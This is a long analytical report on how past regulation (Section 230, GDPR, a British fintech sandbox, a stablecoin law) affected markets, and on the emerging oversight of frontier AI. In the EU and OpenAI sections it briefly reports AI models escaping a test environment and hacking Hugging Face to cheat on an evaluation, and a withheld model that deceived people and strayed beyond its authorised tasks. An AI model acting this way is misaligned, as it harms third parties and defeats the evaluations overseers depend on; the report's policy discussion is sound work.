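Eric Goldman, a law professor, argues that regulators in the mid-1990s could not have foreseen what people would do with the internet, and that writing their guesses into law would have prevented much of it. Pethokoukis quotes him at length and agrees in *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*. In *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025) also credit Section 230 and the hands-off policy with encouraging investment, but none of these writers measures the effect.

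Online sales grew from less than 1% of American retail sales in 1999 to about 16% in 2024, but much of that growth had little to do with Section 230. A shop that sells its own stock online hardly needs protection from liability for what other people post. Until 2018, many online sellers did not have to collect sales tax in states where they had no premises, which let them undercut local shops. The European Union gave websites a similar but weaker protection in 2000, on condition that they removed illegal material once they knew about it. Europe produced far fewer large internet companies, but its many languages and smaller venture capital industry could also explain that.

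Copyright law provides better evidence. In 2008 an American appeals court ruled that a cable company did not infringe copyright by letting customers record programmes on its servers. The economist Josh Lerner compared later venture investment in American cloud computing companies with investment in European ones, which the ruling did not cover. He estimated that the ruling led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion in additional investment over two and a half years. A technology industry association paid for the study, and copyright falls outside Section 230, but the result suggests that investors respond to clear limits on liability.

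The early internet also had more oversight than its admirers sometimes imply. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, whom Pethokoukis quotes, points out that America never created a "Federal Computer Commission" and relied instead on existing laws and agencies. In the mid-1990s many shoppers were afraid to send a credit card number over the internet. But a federal law from the 1970s already limited a cardholder's loss from unauthorised charges to $50, and Netscape built encryption into its web browser, the leading one at the time. These protections dealt with much of the buyers' uncertainty and left less for a new regulator to do.

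### Harms to others and rules that lasted

Section 230 left people to bear much of the harm that online posts caused them. Someone defamed by an anonymous post can sue the author but not the website, and often cannot find the author.

Congress has made only one substantial exception to the law, for sex trafficking, in 2018. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why broader reform stalls. Democrats want websites to be liable for more of the harmful material they leave up, while Republicans want to limit websites' protection when they take material down. In 2015, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans still thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. Few people saw a need for reform while the parties agreed, and by the time many did, the parties wanted different reforms. Palihapitiya's complaint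 that the law is too inflexible to fix therefore describes the politics fairly, though nothing in the law's wording prevents an amendment.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) finds a similar problem in the internet's security. The Department of Defense built the early network for a small group of users who trusted one another. A 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes from a single year, with an average loss of $544,000, and recommended ways to improve security. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. By 2002 the network had so many commercial users and suppliers that, according to the report, the chance to secure its foundations had passed.

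One paper concludes that governments should act while a technology's design can still be changed, and it estimates that poor security costs consumers 0.9 to 4.1% of GDP a year. It also says the missed opportunity costs the country "millions of dollars annually", which is hard to reconcile with that estimate, since 1% of American GDP is roughly $300 billion. Neither figure measures how much a safer design would have saved. The 1988 Morris worm spread through faulty software and weak passwords, so more secure network protocols alone would not have stopped it. A duty to write reasonably secure software might have done more, but according to CSIS, American law still leaves most disputes about faulty software to the licence agreements that users accept.

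Some early weaknesses also proved easier to fix than this history suggests. Most web traffic was still unencrypted in the early 2010s. Browser makers then began to warn users about unencrypted sites, a non-profit offered free certificates, and within a decade most traffic was encrypted. The California report's case is good evidence that known flaws can persist when nobody has a duty to correct them, but not that security rules would have made the internet grow faster, because it grew enormously without them.

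### What the European privacy law required

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Companies need a legal basis for using personal data, and regulators held that for online advertising this normally meant asking users to opt in. Companies may collect only the data they need, and must let people see, correct and erase it. They must report serious data breaches, and many must appoint a data protection officer. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. The law also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU. It does not require companies to get permission before launching a product.

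These rights might have enlarged the market if distrust had been keeping people off websites and apps. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) cites surveys in which 91% of respondents thought people had lost control over how companies collect and use personal information. But most people went online anyway, much as travellers who feared boiler explosions still took steamboats.

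### Venture investment after the privacy law

Jia and colleagues used data on 21,726 investments in technology start-ups between July 2017 and September 2018 to compare how investment changed in the EU and the United States after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Relative to the United States, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. Companies less than three years old were affected most. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the version published in 2021, found that European start-ups also did worse than those in the rest of the world. It found much smaller effects between 2016, when the EU adopted the law, and 2018, when enforcement began.

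The 2018 figures cover only four months under the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. Some investors may also have moved money from Europe to America, which would make the gap between the two regions larger than Europe's own loss. European start-ups still raised more in total in 2018 than in 2017, so the estimates reflect slower growth than in America.

Two of the original researchers returned to the question with data from 2014 to 2019 in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses a triple-difference design, which also compares industries that rely heavily on personal data with industries that do not. If, for example, deals fell by 25% in Europe's data-heavy industries and by 8% in its other industries, but rose by 4% and 2% in the same groups in America, the estimate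 would be (−25 + 8) − (4 − 2) = −19 percentage points. The design removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy.

A second study found that deals in Europe's data-heavy industries that involved American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. American investors also led fewer deals and invested alone less often. This study is more convincing than the first because it covers a longer period and uses a closer comparison, but it supports a narrower conclusion. The law seems to have discouraged foreign investors who had no local partner to help them judge the new legal risk. European investors may have replaced some of the lost investment.

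### The disappearing apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but about 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR enforcement began. The number of available apps fell by almost a third during 2018, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

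The lost apps included some that many people would have used. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, because developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed. Using these figures in a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps in the long run, not counting any value they placed on privacy.

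Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the apps. In December 2017, Google announced that it would require apps to work with newer versions of its software, and it removed those that developers had not updated. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, two months before enforcement of the GDPR began. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and the number in its store hardly changed that spring.

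Janßen and colleagues argued that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the departures. They also found that apps asking for sensitive information were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter. However, Google was also removing apps that collected such information without a privacy policy, so either the law or Google's policy could explain this finding. Comparing countries does not settle the question either. Over the following year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, while the share for six countries outside the EU ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The law may have affected developers everywhere, or something else may have caused the departures.

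The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. But the law may not explain all of it, since the decline began before enforcement and Apple had started in 2017 to reject apps made from commercial templates. The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German developers, in which one in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law therefore reduced the supply of apps, but probably by much less than the headline figures.

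### Fewer trackers for a few months

Websites use outside vendors to supply advertising, count visitors and host videos. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used throughout 2018 when visited by a user who appeared to be in France. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites used 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the big ones, especially Google and Facebook, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated.

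Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising. The number of advertising vendors per site fell by 24% at first and was still down 6% in December, when concentration was still up 6.3%. Three quarters of the initial drop in vendors came within two days of the deadline, which leaves little doubt that the law caused it. The recovery is harder to interpret, because websites had been adding vendors for years and might have added more without the law.

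Weak enforcement probably helped the vendors return. Johnson and colleagues report that 21 of 30 national privacy regulators said they lacked the staff, money or technical means to do their job. Regulators did not impose major fines on websites for this kind of tracking until December 2020. Many websites made it easier to accept tracking than to refuse it, and some started tracking visitors before they answered the consent request. Websites with few European visitors cut the most vendors, possibly because a fine based on worldwide revenue was out of proportion to what they earned in Europe.

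### What users gained

Apps became less intrusive after 2018, although Janßen and colleagues note that this trend had already begun. Users also gained legal rights over their data, and counts of apps or investments do not measure the value of those rights.

There is some evidence that control over their data can make customers more willing to share it. In one experiment that Jia and colleagues describe, people clicked on personalised advertisements more often after a website gave them more control over their information. Miguel Godinho de Matos and Idris Adjerid studied a large European telephone company that asked its customers for consent in the form the new law required. More customers agreed to let the company use their data, and its sales to them rose, though they still refused many of the more intrusive uses. Supporters of oversight hope for this effect, but these customers already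 knew the company, and no one has found a similar gain across a whole market.

In November 2025, more than seven years after enforcement began, the European Commission proposed to loosen parts of the law. Companies would have more time to report data breaches, and users would see fewer consent requests.

### The British sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a government test a product and its own rules at the same time. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced the first one in 2015 and admitted the first companies in November 2016. It chooses companies whose products are new and seem likely to benefit British consumers. Each company gets a case officer, who helps it design a test and obtain authorisation. The company then sells to a limited number of customers for six months, reports the results and can apply for permission to sell more widely.

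Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, studied the first five groups of companies to enter the regulatory sandbox of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), between 2016 and 2019. The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants. In the two years after entering, companies raised 15% more capital, or about $700,000 more, than companies that would enter later. They were also 50% more likely to raise any capital.

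Comparing early entrants with later ones removes part of the selection problem, because the FCA had judged all of them worth admitting, but timing can still bias the comparison. A company may apply just as its product is ready for investors, or delay raising money until it has the FCA's approval. In either case, funding would rise after entry even if the sandbox did nothing to improve the company. The FCA does not publish the names of rejected applicants, so outsiders cannot compare them with accepted ones.

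The pattern of investment suggests that the sandbox reassured investors who knew little about the companies. The gains were larger for small and young firms, and for money from foreign and first-time investors. They were smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law, presumably because those firms needed less help with the rules.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the same five groups. Companies in the sandbox did better than similar companies outside it, but no better than they had done before entering. This would mean that they did better mainly because the FCA picked strong companies. But the fundraising comparison included only 38 sandbox companies and 38 others, so it could easily have missed a 15% gain.

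Hellmann and colleagues also found that after one company entered the sandbox, more start-ups formed in the same industry and raised more money. If those start-ups were copying a product that the FCA had shown it would allow, the sandbox enlarged the market well beyond its own members. But sandbox companies were concentrated in a few industries that already attracted a large share of fast-growing start-ups, and those industries might have kept growing without the sandbox. The FCA could resolve much of this uncertainty by choosing members by lottery whenever it has more qualified applicants than places.

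### A law for stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. *Stablecoins After GENIUS* (2026), a Brookings Institution paper, explains that companies created stablecoins because the prices of Bitcoin and similar currencies moved too much for ordinary payments. The issuer takes in dollars, invests them and promises to buy the tokens back at full value. Buyers cannot easily tell whether the issuer has the money, so the market is prone to the lemons problem.

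In May 2022 TerraUSD, a stablecoin not backed by dollar reserves, lost nearly all its value. USDC, the second-largest stablecoin, briefly fell below 90 cents in March 2023 after a bank that held some of its reserves failed. The total value of stablecoins shrank by about a third between spring 2022 and late 2023, but it recovered and passed its old peak before the United States had a federal stablecoin law.

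President Trump signed the GENIUS Act on 18 July 2025. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Rise and Regulation of Payment Stablecoins* (2026) describes it as a federal framework for who may issue stablecoins and how issuers must manage their reserves. Issuers need a regulator's approval, must hold a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets for every dollar of tokens, and must publish the contents of their reserves each month. Congress left many details to regulators, and the main requirements take effect by 18 January 2027.

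| Date | Approximate value of all stablecoins |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | $188 billion |
| Late 2023 | $124 billion |
| January 2025 | $204 billion |
| July 2025, when the law was signed | $260 billion |
| December 2025 | $305 billion |
| 23 October 2026 | $305 billion |
| 27 November 2026 | $284 billion |

WorldbyFlow's *Does stablecoin reserve growth stabilize or destabilize Treasury markets* (2026) gives the figures for January and December 2025, which match the growth of about 50% for the year reported in the Federal Reserve's *Stablecoins in 2025* (2026). The market grew by about 3.8% a month before the law and 3.5% a month in the rest of the year, so growth did not speed up after the signing. The market stopped growing in 2026. It fell by 7% in the five weeks to late November, according to EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion*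 (2026) and the outlet's October figures.

Investors may have expected the law long before July 2025, in which case it also caused some of the earlier growth. The market shares of individual stablecoins offer another test of the law's effect. The Federal Reserve calculates that USDC holds a full dollar of high-quality reserves for each token, while Tether holds about 74 cents and makes up the rest with riskier assets. If the law had made buyers care more about reserves, they should have moved from Tether to USDC, but in November 2026 Tether still had 61% of the market and USDC 24%, almost exactly their shares when the law was signed.

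One reason may be that most people hold stablecoins to trade other digital currencies, so demand rises and falls with that trade. The Richmond Fed notes that few people use them to pay for ordinary goods and services, though Walmart, Amazon and several large financial institutions are exploring them. If the law enlarges the market, it will probably be by leading such companies to issue or accept stablecoins. The figures so far are not a test of that, because they mostly measure what people expected of the law before its requirements applied.

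### Whose uncertainty the rules removed

| Rule | Who was uncertain before it | What the rule did |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230, 1996 | Websites and their investors, about lawsuits | Removed most of the risk from websites, but left many victims unable to recover their losses |
| GDPR, enforced from 2018 | Many users, though few stayed away | Gave users rights, but gave investors a new legal risk to assess |
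| British sandbox, from 2016 | Investors, about whether regulators would allow a product | Reduced the doubt about the companies it admitted |
| American stablecoin law, 2025 | Some buyers, and large companies thinking of issuing tokens | Set standards for reserves, but left many details to regulators |

Where investors gained confidence, their doubts had mostly been about the law rather than the quality of the product. Section 230 clarified which lawsuits websites were protected from, and the sandbox helped start-ups navigate existing financial rules. A government can remove this kind of doubt without knowing much about the technology, which may be why both policies could work early. But limiting liability and checking a product have very different effects on third parties. Like the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power, Section 230 made investment safer partly by leaving other people with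 the losses.

The EU's privacy law was unlikely to attract new customers, because few people had been avoiding the internet for lack of it. The EU adopted the law to protect a right, and people who value their privacy may reasonably accept fewer apps in return. To judge whether that trade was worthwhile, researchers would need to know how much privacy users gained, but they have measured this far less thoroughly than the number of apps and investments.

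## Oversight of frontier AI and its effects on the market so far

The European Union legislated early on AI, as it had on personal data, while the United States has left most decisions to companies and a few states. Neither requires a company to get a licence before it releases a frontier model. Most of the rules are so new that researchers have had little time to measure their effects.

### What the EU requires of AI developers

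The EU published its AI Act in July 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, matter most for frontier AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of such a model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that acts outside human control. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

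These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk and ask for a model's withdrawal from the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The system relies on disclosure backed by inspection, but if the AI Office acts quickly, its power to seek a model's withdrawal would give it much of the influence of a regulator that approves products before sale.

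EU oversight of AI models may not be fast. Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Gao (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post.

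The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission still says it prefers "technical compliance dialogues", which are talks with developers about their safety work.

### The rules that Europe postponed

The Act also covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Its rules for these uses come closest to approval regulation, because a developer must show that its system meets the requirements before selling it. The developer usually does this check itself, but outside certifiers check some systems, including many in medical devices.

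The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In mid-2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety rules. One reason was that the technical standards did not exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for high-risk AI in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

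Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay gave the EU more time but left the Act's excessive demands in place. It also meant that companies that spent money to comply by August 2026 gained little over those that did nothing, and both now have a reason to wait before spending on the next deadline.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new model before releasing it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency agency within 15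 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not require outside audits or government testing of the models.

New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, because she thought the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

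A $3 million fine equals about 80 minutes of sales for a company with revenue of $20 billion a year. The EU could fine the same company $600 million. The effect of the state laws therefore depends mostly on what readers do with the published reports. New York may eventually go further, because a new office in its financial regulator will administer the law and can write its own rules.

### Washington's voluntary tests

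Congress and the White House have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and officials cannot block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). An unpublished test can still help a company find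 faults, but it gives customers no basis for trusting the model.

Two drafts in Congress would go further. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed barring states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the leading developers would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer groups opposed it. A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would create a legal duty of care for AI companies and let the government stop unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

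Small details determine whether a mandatory test has any force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which a federal centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block the model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Such a rule would work only if the centre had enough staff to test every new model in time.

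| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Type of oversight | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Disclosure and inspection, with power to withdraw a model | EU AI Office |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Proof of compliance before sale | Mostly the developer, sometimes a private certifier |
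| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure | State officials receive reports but do not test models |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Disclosure | New office in the financial regulator |
| Federal order of June 2026 | In force | Voluntary inspection | Federal agencies |
| House draft of June 2026 | Proposed | Disclosure and audits | Auditors |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | Proposed | Duty of care, with power to block a model | Federal government |

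### Growth before the rules

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Data-centre sales at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion in the year to January 2025. In January 2025, SB 53 did not exist and Europe's duties on general-purpose models had not begun. Existing laws on privacy, copyright and consumer protection applied throughout, but no developer had to let an official examine a frontier model. The AI market did not need specialised oversight to reach this size.

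Akerlof's theory suggests that if oversight enlarges the AI market, it should do so in uses where buyers can't easily judge quality. Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite an email can judge the answer at once and may have paid nothing for it, so distrust is unlikely to keep them from using it. It is much harder for a hospital to judge whether a model will give dangerous advice once in 10,000 cases.

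### Do rules make people trust AI, or use it?

The European Commission says on its *AI Act* page that the law and its related programmes "strengthen uptake, investment and innovation". Surveys give this some support. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 43% thought existing safeguards were adequate. But 66% used AI regularly and only 46% were willing to trust it. Many people evidently use AI without trusting it much, so a law could raise trust considerably and still add few users.

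By contrast, an experiment on business managers found that those who read about possible AI regulations were less willing to adopt AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Benjamin Larsen, Yong Suk Lee and Michael Webb published the study, which covered more than a thousand American managers, in 2022. The managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy and bias. They also wanted to spend more on planning their AI strategy and less on buying software and training employees.

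The study recorded only what managers said they would do, some years before ChatGPT, and the regulations would have put duties on their own companies. A manager might react differently to news that a regulator had tested a supplier's model. Still, this is one of the few randomised tests of how regulation affects adoption, and it found that regulation made managers less willing to adopt AI.

Deloitte's surveys of companies trying out generative AI found a similar worry. The share naming regulatory compliance as a barrier rose from 28% to 38% during 2024. Even so, the share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that used AI grew from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat. The AI Act passed during those years, though most of it did not yet apply. These figures cannot show whether businesses would have adopted AI faster without the law.

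### Late launches in Europe

European users have waited longer for several AI products:

- Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023, but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator said it had too little information.
- Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU in March 2025.
- Apple released its AI features for the iPhone in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU about five months later.

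These delays are weak evidence about the AI Act, because its duties for general-purpose models took effect after all three launches. Google's and Meta's delays involved privacy law, while Apple blamed Europe's competition rules for large digital platforms. The delays do show that a company will hold back an AI product when it is unsure how a regulator will apply the law, and that Europeans then wait longer for the product. Companies that dislike a law may also have a motive to blame it for a delay, so their explanations call for some caution.

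### Investment

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* puts private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion in 2024. No European country came close, including Britain, which has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act and attracted $4.5 billion. Critics of the Act sometimes cite this gap, but American companies also have more venture capital, larger cloud computing businesses and a bigger home market, and they were far ahead before the EU passed the law.

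A study like the ones on the EU's privacy law might separate these causes by comparing European start-ups that the Act regulates heavily with those it barely affects. Investors' changing expectations would complicate the comparison. They have known since 2021 that an AI law was coming, so part of its effect may have come years before enforcement, and the 2026 postponement changed their expectations again.

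The state laws are even harder to study. A frontier developer sells the same model across the country, so a Texan benefits from a report that California requires. Researchers therefore cannot compare states with and without the law. Companies on either side of the $500 million threshold would make a better comparison, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 complicates any estimate for that year.

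### What insurers and business customers want

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. If a company cannot insure against an AI system's mistakes, it will be slower to use one where mistakes are expensive. A credible audit might persuade insurers to cover the risk, much as aircraft licensing may have done in the late 1920s. But insurers also fear that a single fault in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. An audit could make such a fault less likely, but insurers would still face many claims at once if one occurred.

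Business customers already ask for some private checks. By early 2025, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic had obtained certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. No law required the certificates, so the companies presumably expected them to help sales. The certificate confirms that a company has sensible procedures for managing AI, but not that a particular model is safe.

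### AI companies ask for limits

The largest AI companies now want the government to restrain them. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory testing for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). In September, within nine hours of one another, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

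In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposes a general pause but wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company that builds a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

The waiting period is the most unusual part of this plan. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, and each model did much of the work on its successor, a 75-day wait could stretch the cycle to about eight and a half months. The delay would be shorter if engineers and older models could make progress during the wait. Evaluators would have that time to find faults before they spread to the next model.

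David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The waiting period does not fit that charge. In Stigler's account, an industry usually seeks rules that keep newcomers out, and the waiting period would mostly slow the leaders and give their rivals time to catch up. But the leaders could still gain, because they spend enormous sums to keep pace with one another, and a law that slowed all of them would let each spend less without falling behind. Audits and embedded evaluators would also cost a small company more in proportion to its sales, unless the law exempted it. The details of the eventual bill, especially the size of company it covers, will be better evidence of capture than the motives of the people who proposed it.

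Like American aviation businesses in the 1920s, these companies are asking to be regulated, but they give a different reason. The aviation businesses thought licensing would bring in passengers. Berkowitz describes the AI companies' stance in September as putting safety ahead of growth "even at a cost". AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. These are arguments for accepting a slower market to avoid harm, so they don't support Palihapitiya's claim that oversight makes markets grow.

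### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more often and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

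OpenAI gave up revenue to do this without being ordered to by any official, which is evidence against the view that AI companies will sell anything the law permits. But one refusal is little evidence of how accurate OpenAI's checks are. In the inspection example, the market depended on the share of bad products that pass, and outsiders cannot work out that share from one failed product that a company chose to discuss. OpenAI was also subject to oversight when it decided, because the EU had gained the power seven weeks earlier to fine the company and seek the withdrawal of its models. The Hugging Face attack had already embarrassed the company too.

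### Private auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts check what AI companies claim about safety and security. They argue that published information is not enough because many important details are confidential and hard for a layperson to interpret. Auditors would see internal records, interview staff and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to give investors and customers more confidence, especially in fields where mistakes are costly.

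The paper defines four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can tell them:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
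| 3 | Take fewer of the company's statements for granted than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The labels could reduce false assurance, since a customer who knows that an audit reached only level 1 would know not to read too much into it. Findings would also expire when the facts behind them changed, which can happen within days with AI. However, the audits available today depend on the company's honesty, which is what a distrustful customer doubts.

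Brundage and colleagues want limits on auditors' conflicts of interest and an official "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they check, a problem the steamboat inspectors of 1838 also had.

The claim that audits will enlarge the market is still a prediction. Some of its many signatories work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, and they would probably gain from a larger market for audits. The evidence on coronary stents is encouraging because doctors used more of the stents that had gone through demanding trials. But the doctors could read the trial results, whereas AI companies could keep much of an audit report confidential.

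### Licensed regulators and an industry body

Hadfield and Clark's proposal would go beyond voluntary audits by requiring every AI company to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The government would inspect these regulators and could take away their licences. To stop them from competing by being lenient, it would have to measure their results. That is hard when the harm is rare and very large, because a regulator that missed a catastrophic risk might still have excellent results for years.

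Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, also proposes a simpler first step, in which developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they trained and tested them. Businesses could lawfully buy only registered models, so suspending a registration would quickly take a dangerous model off the market. Registration would cost little, require no particular test, and let officials learn about the technology before they wrote detailed rules. But a suspension would also cut off every business that relied on the model, so officials might hesitate to impose one.

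Google's proposed industry body, like Gruver's, would be modeled on FINRA, which American stockbrokers must join and pay for. Such a body could hire AI experts at industry salaries and update its standards faster than Congress can amend a law.

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than finance, though, which weakens the comparison. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm has much influence over it. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier AI companies. If they funded their own regulator, it could lose a fifth of its income when one left, and the five could easily agree on standards that suited only them. The institute suggests that with so few companies, the government could assess them itself, possibly faster and with more independence. That would avoid the conflict of interest, but the government would have to compete with the AI companies for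 a small group of experts.

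## Where the comparison with frontier AI holds and where it fails

The comparison with stockbroking is weak because so few companies develop frontier AI. Every other historical precedent needs the same check. Rules that reassured investors or made steamboats safer depended on particular conditions, only some of which hold for frontier AI.

### Hidden information and requests for rules

An AI developer knows far more about how safe its model is than buyers and investors can easily find out. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most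 informative. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and its new shareholders cannot see that evidence.

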